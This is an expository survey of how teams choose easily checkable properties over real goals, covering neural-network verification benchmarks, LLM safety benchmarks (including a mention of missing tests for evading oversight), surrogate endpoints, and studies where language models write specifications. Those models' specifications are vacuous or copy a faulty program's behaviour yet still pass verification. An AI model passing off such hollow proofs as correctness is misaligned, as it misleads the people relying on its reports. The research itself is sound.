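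The proposers took sentences from the class they call positive and generated variants of each with the same meaning, by adding typos, changing words and having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. Another model, Sentence-BERT, converts sentences into lists of numbers, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers for each. The proposers then took the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence, defined by the lowest and highest values of each of the 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the positive label at every point in the box. The competition used 1,080 such problems, with a limit of 20 seconds for each.

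The boxes improve on a fixed radius because actual rephrasings determine their shape. But suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can double her blood thinner after missing a dose. The proof covers her question only if its 30 numbers fall inside one of the boxes, and a phrasing that nobody generated may well fall outside all of them. Each box also contains points that match no sentence, and perhaps some sentences with a different meaning.

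The property also requires only positive labels, so a classifier that labelled every sentence positive would pass all 1,080 problems, much as the "aspirin" classifier is robust at every photograph. If positive marks the questions that need special handling, this makes some sense, because missing one is probably worse than a false alarm. But a usable filter also has to let ordinary questions through, which is a separate property.

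The largest gap comes after the classifier. The proposers suggest using verified models to filter user input before it reaches a larger system. The hazard is what that system then tells the patient about her blood thinner, which the property does not constrain. In requirements engineering terms, the requirement R is about advice, while the specification S is about labels on questions. To get from S to R, one must assume that new questions fall inside the boxes and also specify how the chatbot answers the questions that the filter flags. The benchmark is a reasonable test of verifiers, and its proposers do not claim that it makes a medical chatbot safe.

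### Benchmarks closer to the hazard

The four benchmarks with physical or safety constraints show that verifiers can do better than this. The four are the power grid benchmark, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and two control benchmarks.

One of the two, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a network that controls a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. Its property uses a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns each state of the drone a number that behaves rather like stored energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state where it is below some value c, a drone that starts in that region stays there and settles at the target. The task is to prove the property on randomly chosen rings of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Showing that a drone reliably returns to a steady hover is much closer to what a safety engineer wants than showing that an image keeps its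 label.

The other control benchmark, cersyve, uses a network called a safety certificate, which marks some states of a system as safe. For all states within given bounds, the verifier has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that a system in a marked state will still be in a marked state at the next step. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state never breaks the constraint. The benchmark covers nine control tasks. According to its proposal, most other benchmarks consider only small regions around data samples or part of the state space.

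These properties are possible partly because of the inputs. ACAS Xu has five input measurements, the quadrotor has six, and the cersyve tasks have between two and six. Each is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write "too close" or "too fast" as a number. The image benchmarks mostly have thousands of inputs, and no single one represents a quantity like distance or speed. A team working on images may therefore check properties further from the hazard, even if it is as conscientious as a team working on drones.

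The tools' limits also affect the control benchmarks. The quadrotor's equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, which are hard for verifiers to handle, so the benchmark's proof uses a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion instead. A claim about a physical drone would need the domain assumption that the approximation is close enough.

The choice of competition also affects the count. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2022) describe a category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, as complementary to VNN-COMP. VNN-COMP focuses on what a network outputs for a given input, while the ARCH-COMP category covers how a whole system controlled by a network behaves over time. The category ran again in 2026 with four tools and 12 benchmarks. A survey of ARCH-COMP would include far more properties about where a vehicle ends up.

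VNN-COMP compares verifiers for speed and scale, which requires problems that current tools can only just solve. The contest is not a safety case, and nobody who proposed a shrunken vision transformer claimed that it was safe to use in a car. The count is still useful to someone writing a safety case, because it shows which properties come with working tools, a standard notation and examples to copy.

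Building those tools may also be getting easier. Vibecheck took second place in 2026. Its team built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI system that writes software, and entered it in every benchmark. If more teams can build a capable verifier that quickly, more properties will become checkable, but somebody will still have to work out what the dosing assistant's specification should include.

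### How far the proofs reach

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite 70 papers that treat a model as more secure if it resists restricted changes to its input. They argue that papers proposing defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In the usual game, an attacker receives a correctly classified image and may change it only slightly, often so slightly that a person would not notice.

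Real attackers seldom have to obey that rule. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get past a copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with cropping, a thick border or a recording of a television screen, as long as the picture is watchable. Other attackers can start from any input they like, so long as it does not look suspicious, and some have no restriction at all. Gilmer and colleagues exempt older work on spam and malware from this criticism, some of which had justified its assumptions about attackers. They also accept that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes.

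Some benchmarks have since moved towards changes that happen in the real world. The slanted digits in VNN-COMP 2025 come from a benchmark about shifts in real data, and MetaRoom deals with a robot's camera moving around indoors. MetaRoom's movements are realistic in kind but very small, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera would move much further than that in ordinary use, such as when the robot rolls across a carpet.

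Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, investigated whether such small regions ever contain the inputs that a system receives. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and measured the distance between every two images of the same digit as the largest difference in any single pixel. The smallest distance for each digit was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. This measure can give large distances even for similar images. If two people write a 1 in slightly different places, some pixel is nearly black in one image and nearly white in the other, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1.

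Geng and colleagues report that regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images. A more powerful verifier would not solve this. In one of their examples, a test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from the nearest training image, but the network reads an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. Any region that could truthfully be verified around the training image therefore stops short of the test image.

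They propose defining the region by what happens inside the network. For each digit, they record which neurons are on, and which are off, for at least 99% of the training images. They then prove that every input that produces the pattern for a 1 gets the label 1. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. This is an improvement, but the specification now depends on the network under test. The proof shows that inputs matching the network's internal pattern for a 1 get that label, which is weaker than showing that the network correctly labels what a person would call a 1. The region also includes images that don't look like anything recognisable.

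Robustness checks can also flag errors that are not really errors. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran a leading verifier on networks from VNN-COMP to find counterexamples. In one, the original image was labelled 0 but also looked like a 6, and the network called the altered version a 6. They checked the counterexamples by hand for one network on each of two datasets. A person might accept the network's label in more than a tenth of the counterexamples on handwritten digits and in about 6% of those on small colour photographs. Most of the counterexamples were real mistakes, so the check is still useful for finding faults.

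Verifiers could handle broader properties than the ones people usually give them. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write that the field considers "almost exclusively" local specifications, which apply only near known inputs. Extending local robustness to every input takes some care, because if no label may change within ε of any input, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can comply. One can get from any image to any other in steps smaller than ε, and the label could not change at any step.

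Boetius and Leue therefore use weaker versions, such as one that limits how much the network's scores may change between nearby inputs. They build one small auxiliary network to generate pairs of inputs and another to compare the results, and place two copies of the original network between them. An existing verifier can treat the whole assembly as a single network. The same method can express the property that an output never rises when a certain input rises. A dosing team could use this to require that the recommended dose never goes up as kidney function gets worse, at least for drugs where that rule is right. Large networks may still be too slow to check this way, and Boetius and Leue say that specialised techniques remain necessary.

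### Safety benchmarks for general-purpose models

No one can yet prove much about a large language model, so developers test it on benchmarks. Yu and colleagues, whose exposure-weighted failure rates came up earlier, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of a risk and how well they understand it. Of these, 170 test only predefined, known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already expect. Five deal with problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data, and two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. The review describes the usual prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement".

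The figure of 170 is only limited evidence of selection by checkability, since a risk may be known because it has already hurt people, and a sensible tester would start there. The scoring figures are stronger evidence. In 166 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A pass rate is easy to calculate and compare, but it doesn't show how severe the failures are.

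The reviewers also found that 143 benchmarks use a single exchange with the model, although people often reveal a problem gradually over a long conversation. Only 72 include a statement of what they leave out. Adding one would be among the easiest fixes, since it takes a paragraph of writing and no new tests. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as a guide to trends.

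They also built a small benchmark that starts from a harm, in this case the harm to American teenagers who turn to chatbots about their mental health. It uses survey data on how common each problem is, a clinical scale for severity, and conversations in which the teenager may hint at the problem or disguise it as fiction. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for gpt-5.6-sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT.

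A pass rate would have shown no difference between the two models. The harm-based estimate is more relevant but much less certain, because it depends on guesses about how often teenagers ask for such advice and on an AI grader that matched an expert exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. Yu and colleagues present the result as an illustration, not a count of injuries.

A second survey, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), looked at individual questions. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies for them to evaluate. *Bench-2-CoP* compared that list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Five came from leading developers' public documents, and the sixth was a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. A language model decided which items on the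 list each question tested, and its decisions agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

More than 100,000 questions matched the tendency to make things up, and about 56,000 matched discriminatory bias. Another 31 matched offensive hacking, 17 matched chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 5 matched autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

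The zeros depend heavily on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Nearly 60% of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic and professional subjects. Nobody would expect such questions to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety, and a SecureBio test that two of the five developers had used. Including the SecureBio test would probably have raised the figure for biological threats. The six benchmarks also exclude developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. The survey therefore supports its conclusion that public benchmarks are not enough by themselves, but it does not show that nobody tests for loss of control.

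The large numbers also need careful interpretation. A wrong answer on MMLU counts towards making things up, though the model may just not have known the answer. About 9,500 questions seem to test whether a model can handle several kinds of input, such as images and sound, but most of them only describe something visual in words. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A question can fit under the heading of a risk and still reveal little about that risk.

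Public coverage has broadened since. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) worked from the four main risks in the same Code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They picked the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence about each risk, and tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. This set has less than 1% as many questions as the earlier survey but includes a whole category for loss of control, so the number of questions is evidently a poor measure of coverage.

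Emmerson and colleagues also reworded the items and placed them in simulated working situations. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted each model's worst response to an item instead of its average. Coverage is still uneven, and they warn that some harms may be weakly represented or missing. They also say that matching benchmarks to risks required judgement, and that experts could disagree with their choices.

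In their trial of the public dashboard, 20 of 21 volunteers agreed that they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 agreed that they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample is small, and the volunteers rated their own understanding. Still, the designers built the dashboard specifically to make its assumptions visible, and most published benchmark scores come with much less explanation.

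### Reasons behind the choices

A survey can count the properties that people checked, but not the ones they considered and dropped. For example, a team might spend a month trying to specify the right dose, give up, and publish a benchmark that checks only for valid JSON. A reader could not distinguish this team from one that had never thought about doses.

Researchers may also have had good reasons for choosing the properties that dominate the counts. The original discovery about altered images and the convenience of comparing tools may be enough to explain the focus on local robustness. Habit may play a part, since the 2025 competition reused two image benchmarks from 2022. Developers may test for bias so often because the public complains about it. Each of these influences would produce much the same counts as a preference for properties that are easy to check.

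The competition entrants who explained how they adapted their networks come closest to giving a motive. But they were preparing problems for a contest that only accepts what its tools can read, and they might check different things before selling a product. To find out whether ease of checking drives the choice, researchers would have to keep the goal fixed, vary only how easy each measure is to use, and see whether people choose differently.

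## Experiments in which an easy measure stood in for the goal

Economists, accounting researchers and cardiologists have each run experiments close to this design. None studied assurance engineers, so their results apply to safety cases only to the extent that the situations are similar.

### Five mountains and a ruby

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested whether showing people a fairly good option stops them from finding a better one. Groups of five played an online game with five mountains, each hiding one gem. A mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. The values varied between rounds, but in one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The players took turns choosing a mountain, and could see which ones earlier players had chosen but not what was there. After the last choice,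 everyone saw all the gems the group had uncovered, then chose again from the same mountains. Both times, each player earned the full value of the gem in their mountain, however many others had picked it.

In some rounds the players began with no information, and in others the experimenters showed them what one mountain held. The table gives the averages from 480 rounds with 120 participants.

| Gem shown at the start | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one |
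|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing the group a ruby cut its earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Showing a topaz had no significant effect on either.

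This could happen even if the players understood the game fully. Suppose they can see a ruby worth 6. A player who takes it in both periods earns 12. A player who first tries an unknown mountain earns 4 on average, then takes the diamond if she found one and the ruby otherwise, which averages 7. Her total averages 11, so she earns 1 less by exploring. But if she finds a diamond, the other four players can move to it too, so each of them gains 1 on average from her attempt. The group would earn 3 more in total if she explored, but she would earn less. A player who cares only about her own earnings therefore takes the ruby and hopes that somebody else explores. This conflict disappears when the players know nothing at the start, because all the mountains look equally good and nobody gives up earnings by spreading out.

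The data fit this account of free-riding reasonably well. Players who made more mistakes in the comprehension quiz were no more likely to take the ruby in the first period, and experience with the game made no difference, but more risk-averse players took it more often. Players also explored more than the theory predicts, since purely self-interested players would not have explored any unknown mountains.

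Groups that saw a ruby did better than uninformed groups in the first period but lost more than that gain in the second. An assurance team that immediately chooses a property its tools can check may similarly look productive for a while.

The comparison with assurance works best when teams can copy one another. If one hospital worked out how to specify a correct dose, every other hospital could use the specification, but the first would do all the work and take all the risk of failure. Each hospital might therefore verify JSON and wait for another to specify the dose, even if all of them knew that doses matter more. Unlike in the multitask model, nobody has to offer a bonus for the easy work.

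Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, seeing a ruby reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, and the estimate was only marginally significant. When only the first player could earn anything, the effect on exploration disappeared. Each of these versions had only 120 rounds. VNN-COMP doesn't have this kind of competition, because a tool earns full points for a proof even if every other tool finds it.

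### Genes that are cheap to study

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. They used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. For every disease, they took the best-scoring gene found by 2000 and classed it as low, medium or high in value. They compared diseases whose best early find was medium with those whose best was low, and counted the discovery of a high-value gene as a breakthrough.

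In all three of the paper's estimates, the diseases with the more promising start were less likely to have a breakthrough, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The abstract and introduction report a gap of 16 percentage points and a dataset of 3,864 diseases, while the results section reports 10.5 points and 5,519 diseases. With scores from the database's 2015 release, the gap is 4.9 points and only marginally significant.

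Two diseases illustrate the pattern. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later research focused on that gene, and scientists did not identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a condition affecting the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

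Some diseases may have no better gene to find, so the researchers looked only at diseases for which scientists had found a high-value gene by 2019. Among these, a medium-value early find still went with a longer wait. Exploration of new genes also dropped by about 24% after a medium-value discovery. The scores are a weakness because DisGeNET calculated them with hindsight and partly from the number of publications, so a gene can gain a little value just because scientists keep studying it.

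The study's analysis of mouse genes is its closest parallel to choosing properties because they can be checked. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if mice have a version of it. Such genes appear in publications 2.6 years earlier than others and are about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000, though they don't necessarily matter more for a given disease. If many of the mouse-shared genes for a disease are of medium value, scientists are likely to find one early because those genes are convenient to study. Hoelzemann and colleagues use this to estimate that a medium-value find reduces the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because the comparison group includes diseases that already had a high-value gene by 2000, and those count as breakthroughs automatically.

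As in the game, the effect was clearest for diseases that few scientists worked on, at about 17 points. For diseases that many scientists worked on, the effect was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect just as large.

### Managers who lose sight of the goal

A firm that wants satisfied customers might track survey scores, and its managers may begin to act as if a high score were the same as a satisfied customer. The accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In two experiments, they found that it was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several.

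*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, a brain-scanning experiment, suggests that measures are attractive partly because they seem more concrete than strategy. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases describing measures than to phrases describing strategy. "Verified for every input" may have a similar advantage over "safe for patients", though the study did not test safety claims.

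Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine managing a city's water treatment plant and to choose among nine ways of cutting costs. All nine met the numerical standard for water quality, but Akinyele warned them that lower quality could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill. Half the participants received fixed pay, and the others received 20% of whatever they saved the plant. On a nine-point scale, where a higher number meant putting savings further ahead of quality, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible about savings made no significant difference.

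Akinyele interprets the effect of the bonus as surrogation, but it could also be self-interest. A participant who understood what the extra microorganisms might do could still have picked a cheaper treatment for the bonus. UNSW Business School's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* attributes a well-known case at Wells Fargo to surrogation, and the same doubt applies there. The American bank judged its sales strategy by the number of accounts per customer, and ended up with 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. Staff who opened an account without asking the customer presumably knew that this was not good service.

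Some changes reduced surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who took part in choosing the strategy were less prone to it. Deliberating about the strategy without making the choice had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023) found that letting managers adapt their measures helped when the business environment was changing quickly and when investing in one thing meant giving up another. UNSW Business School gives the example of a car maker that judges innovation by counting new features. Managers who may change that measure have to ask whether it still fits, which makes them more likely to notice that the number of new features is not the same as innovation.

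These results suggest that an assurance team should involve engineers in deciding what the system must achieve, rather than hand them a list of properties to prove. Presenting the safety goal at a meeting would probably not be enough. But involving engineers only helps those who have lost sight of the goal. Someone who is waiting for another hospital to specify doses already knows that valid JSON is not the goal, and needs a reason to do the work before the other hospital does.

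### The drugs that suppressed the wrong danger

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were at greater risk of sudden death if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Several drugs could suppress those beats, and a portable recorder could count them, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by counting deaths as well as extra heartbeats.

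According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989. They first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, judging by the recordings, and found one for 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. This selection favoured the treatment, since it had already succeeded by the trial's own measure in everyone compared.

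Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). This is roughly one additional death for every 22 people treated. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, the events the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 33 in the treated group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued to test a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part too because of excess deaths, according to a trial record on Veeva.

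Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the result "especially surprising" because these patients had been at only moderate risk. The measure had seemed sensible. Extra beats were associated with sudden death, the recorder counted them well enough, and the drugs suppressed them, so better recordings would not have revealed the problem.

Unlike giving a patient a drug, proving something about a system doesn't change it. But a team may retrain or redesign a system so that it can prove the property, and that change can have side effects, as a drug can. The *Preliminary report* also limits its conclusion to patients with no symptoms or very mild ones, and one disastrous result doesn't show that stand-in measures usually mislead.

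### What a good surrogate needs

Medical researchers use surrogate endpoints, which are measures that stand in for the outcome they care about. These are useful because, as *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) explains, measuring the real outcome can be expensive, slow or invasive. For example, doctors may measure the peak level of an enzyme in the blood to judge how much heart muscle a patient has lost.

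In 1989, the year of the trial's preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid surrogate. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, one should be able to conclude that it has no effect on the outcome. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) sets out his condition in two parts. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, they are:

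1. Y ⊥ T | S
2. S and Y are correlated.

The first line means that among patients with the same value of S, treatment status gives no further information about Y, so the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats met the second condition, since patients who had more of them were more likely to die. If they had also met the first, drugs that suppressed them should have reduced deaths. Deaths rose, so the drugs must have affected survival in a way the heartbeat count did not reflect.

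The first condition is hard to test, because a hidden common cause can make it fail even when the treatment works only through the surrogate. Suppose damaged heart muscle causes both extra beats and death. A patient on placebo with few extra beats probably has a fairly healthy heart, while a patient on the drug may have few because the drug suppressed them. Comparing patients with the same number of extra beats would therefore make the drug look dangerous even if it did no harm. The randomised comparison of deaths avoids this problem because it does not group patients by their extra beats after treatment.

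Surrogates have a mixed record. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) reports that in medical trials the first condition often failed where researchers could test it. Many of those studies used one or a few measures, and a large set covering more of the path from treatment to outcome may work better.

To apply Prentice's definition to a verified property, let T be the change a team makes to obtain the property, S whether the property holds, and Y harm to patients. Systems with the property must do less harm on average, and the property must also account for the change's entire effect on the rate of harm. If the dosing team retrained its pill classifier to make it locally robust, and the new version was worse at reading worn tablets, the proof would succeed but patients could be less safe than before.

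With software, unlike with hearts, engineers can sometimes work out the link between a property and a hazard by logic. For example, they don't need a trial to confirm the link between valid JSON and the screen that keeps showing the previous patient's dose. The team would still have to consider what else its fix does. A filter that blocks malformed messages, for instance, may leave the nurse with no dose at all.

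If the team can't show by logic alone that a change reduces harm, it needs to count harms with and without the change, and small benefits are very hard to detect. In the invented figures for the dosing assistant, the two proofs together reduced harms from 60 to 54 per 100,000 prescriptions. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 2.5 million prescriptions for each version. Few hospitals could run it, which is a fair reason for relying on something easier to measure. But if the change multiplied harms by 2.5, as the heart drugs did with deaths, about 20,000 prescriptions for each version would be enough, so a hospital could rule out an increase that large with far less data than it would need to confirm a small benefit.

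Even a surrogate that passes such a test can go out of date. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026) simulates a case in which researchers estimate the link between surrogate and outcome from 50,000 past observations, but the link changes before their experiment begins. The treatment still works entirely through the surrogate, so the first of Prentice's conditions still holds. But in the largest shift, each unit of improvement in the surrogate produces 0.9 units of outcome instead of 0.5, so a forecast based on the old data would predict only 56% of the treatment's real effect. For the same reason, a hospital that had compared its robustness scores with actual dosing errors would have to repeat the comparison after replacing its cameras or changing its tablet suppliers.

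## Experiments with language models that write their own specifications

A language model chooses which property to prove whenever a developer describes a task in English and has the model write both the program and its specification. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification, and researchers can test how much the specification rules out. None of the experiments on people asked participants to choose the property themselves.

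*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the model writes the postcondition "the result is at least 0". For the list [5, 3, 7], the right answer is 7, but a program that always returns 0 also meets the postcondition, so a verifier will prove it correct. A better postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, which rules out 0 but still allows 100. If the specification also requires the result to be in the list, 7 is the only permitted answer.

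In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a specification sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. A verifier checks only soundness, so the postcondition "true", which every program meets, always passes. A weak specification also limits what can be proved about the rest of a system, because a verifier uses only a program's specification, not its code, when it checks calls to that program. If the specification for the largest-number program doesn't state that the result is in the list, no other part of the system can rely on that fact, even though the code guarantees it.

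### Proofs without postconditions

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline, published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in 2025, in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They used Claude Opus 4.7, gave it ten attempts at each problem in three sets of short Python problems, and checked the results at three levels: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program has any postcondition, and whether a postcondition refers to a definition, such as what counts as a correct maximum, in a separate specification file.

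| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about whether the program's output was correct.

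The prompt probably explains much of this. The worked example that Li and colleagues gave the model has no postcondition either. It lists some expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs, and Opus 4.7 wrote programs with the same structure. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model avoids hard properties when asked for them. But a developer could still truthfully report from these results that 99.1% of programs were verified, even though hardly any of the proofs concerned the task.

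Even so, 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests. Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without one, 80.2% against 94.2%. Vempaty and colleagues warn against concluding that writing specifications caused the difference, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as problem difficulty.

The third-level check, which takes less than ten milliseconds, is also a proxy because it looks only at names, as Vempaty and colleagues make clear. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input", written directly into the program, is meaningful but fails the check because it refers to no separate definition. A postcondition that refers to a definition called "MaxCorrect" passes even if that definition is true of every output.

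The researchers built it after finding similar failures in their own pipeline, VCG. In an internal audit, about 27% of the verified components failed the check, though they say confirming this figure would require the original records. VCG now rejects any component that fails. On two sets of Rust programming problems, it produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified samples, of which 124 (11.48%) and 229 (14.82%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in translating the Dafny code to Rust, and the researchers did not separate these causes.

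A further check on the second set tested the specifications more directly. It converted each postcondition into a small program, ran it on right and wrong outputs, and compared the precondition (the condition on inputs) with the intended one. Of the 1,316 verified samples whose code had passed the hidden tests, 535 (40.7%) also passed every part of this check. In the other 781, the code appeared to work, but the specification apparently did not describe the task adequately.

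### Specifications that copy the mistake

If models simply chose easy properties, their bad specifications would probably be mostly weak. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a situation where models could make another kind of error. They gave three models 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with the English description of its problem. The models had to write a specification for checking each program against its description, and were not told that the programs were wrong. Because every program was faulty, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

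Wang and colleagues classed a passing specification as weak if it was too loose to expose the fault and as misled if it followed the program's faulty behaviour. For example, if a program returns the last number in a list instead of the largest, "the result is at least 0" would be a weak postcondition, while "the result equals the last number" would be a misled one because it precisely describes the wrong behaviour.

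| Result for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so verification failed | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Verification failed, but specification wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Verified, misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Verified, weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, though only narrowly for DeepSeek-v4-pro. Verified specifications of either kind were fairly rare (185 of 2,709 attempts), but only about a quarter of attempts gave a faithful specification.

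The classification is approximate. Wang and colleagues turned each specification into checks that run alongside the program, tried up to 40 test cases, and sorted the specifications by how often the checks stopped the program on tests it failed and on tests it passed. Under the rule as they describe it, a specification that copied the program's mistake might not stop the failing runs and so be labelled weak. Their hand-labelled sample of 150 specifications, of which 48 were misled and 27 weak, is better evidence for the split. The automatic labels agreed with the hand labels only moderately. The large unclassified group for GPT-5.5 may include good specifications that were too complex for the method. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

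These results count against the simple explanation that models choose undemanding properties. But the study's results on 500 correct programs suggest that copying the code is also an easy way to get a proof. When the models saw only the code, 22.7% of their specifications verified, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the English description.

One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by a ring at each step, and the program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the description, it defined the number step by step, as the problem does, with 4(n − 1) new cells at step n. That specification is arguably more faithful, but showing that it matches the formula requires a proof by induction, which the verifier could not find. A team that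 kept only specifications that verify would keep the copied formula and discard the independent definition, so it would be selecting for checkability even if it had no preference for weak properties and the model had no tendency to write them.

Wang and colleagues had each model work out the requirements and then revise its specification using the verifier's error messages, with another model judging whether to stop. Revision raised the total number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 680 to 799, although GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251. The procedure could stop while verification was still failing, so a model did not have to keep changing a good specification until the faulty program passed.

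### Measuring strength with seeded faults

Engineers have long judged software tests by mutation analysis, which means putting deliberate mistakes into a program and counting how many the tests catch. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the method to formal specifications. If a specification still accepts a program's results after researchers add a mistake to the program, it is too weak to rule out that mistake.

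Huang and colleagues seed the faults in the outputs. Their program for finding the largest number in a list returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and −1 for an empty list. They pair the first list with the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list with 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists, and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, rejects the 3 but accepts the other three wrong answers, so it scores 1/4. Adding that the result must be in the list rules out 14 and 100, which raises the score to 3/4. To reject all four, the specification must also cover the empty list.

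Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, seed faults in the code. They look at assertions, conditions placed at points inside a program that should hold whenever the program reaches them. Starting from a correct program, they make one-line changes that resemble natural coding mistakes, and keep the versions that pass at least one test and fail at least one. For each assertion, they calculate

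completeness = faulty versions rejected / faulty versions that could affect the assertion.

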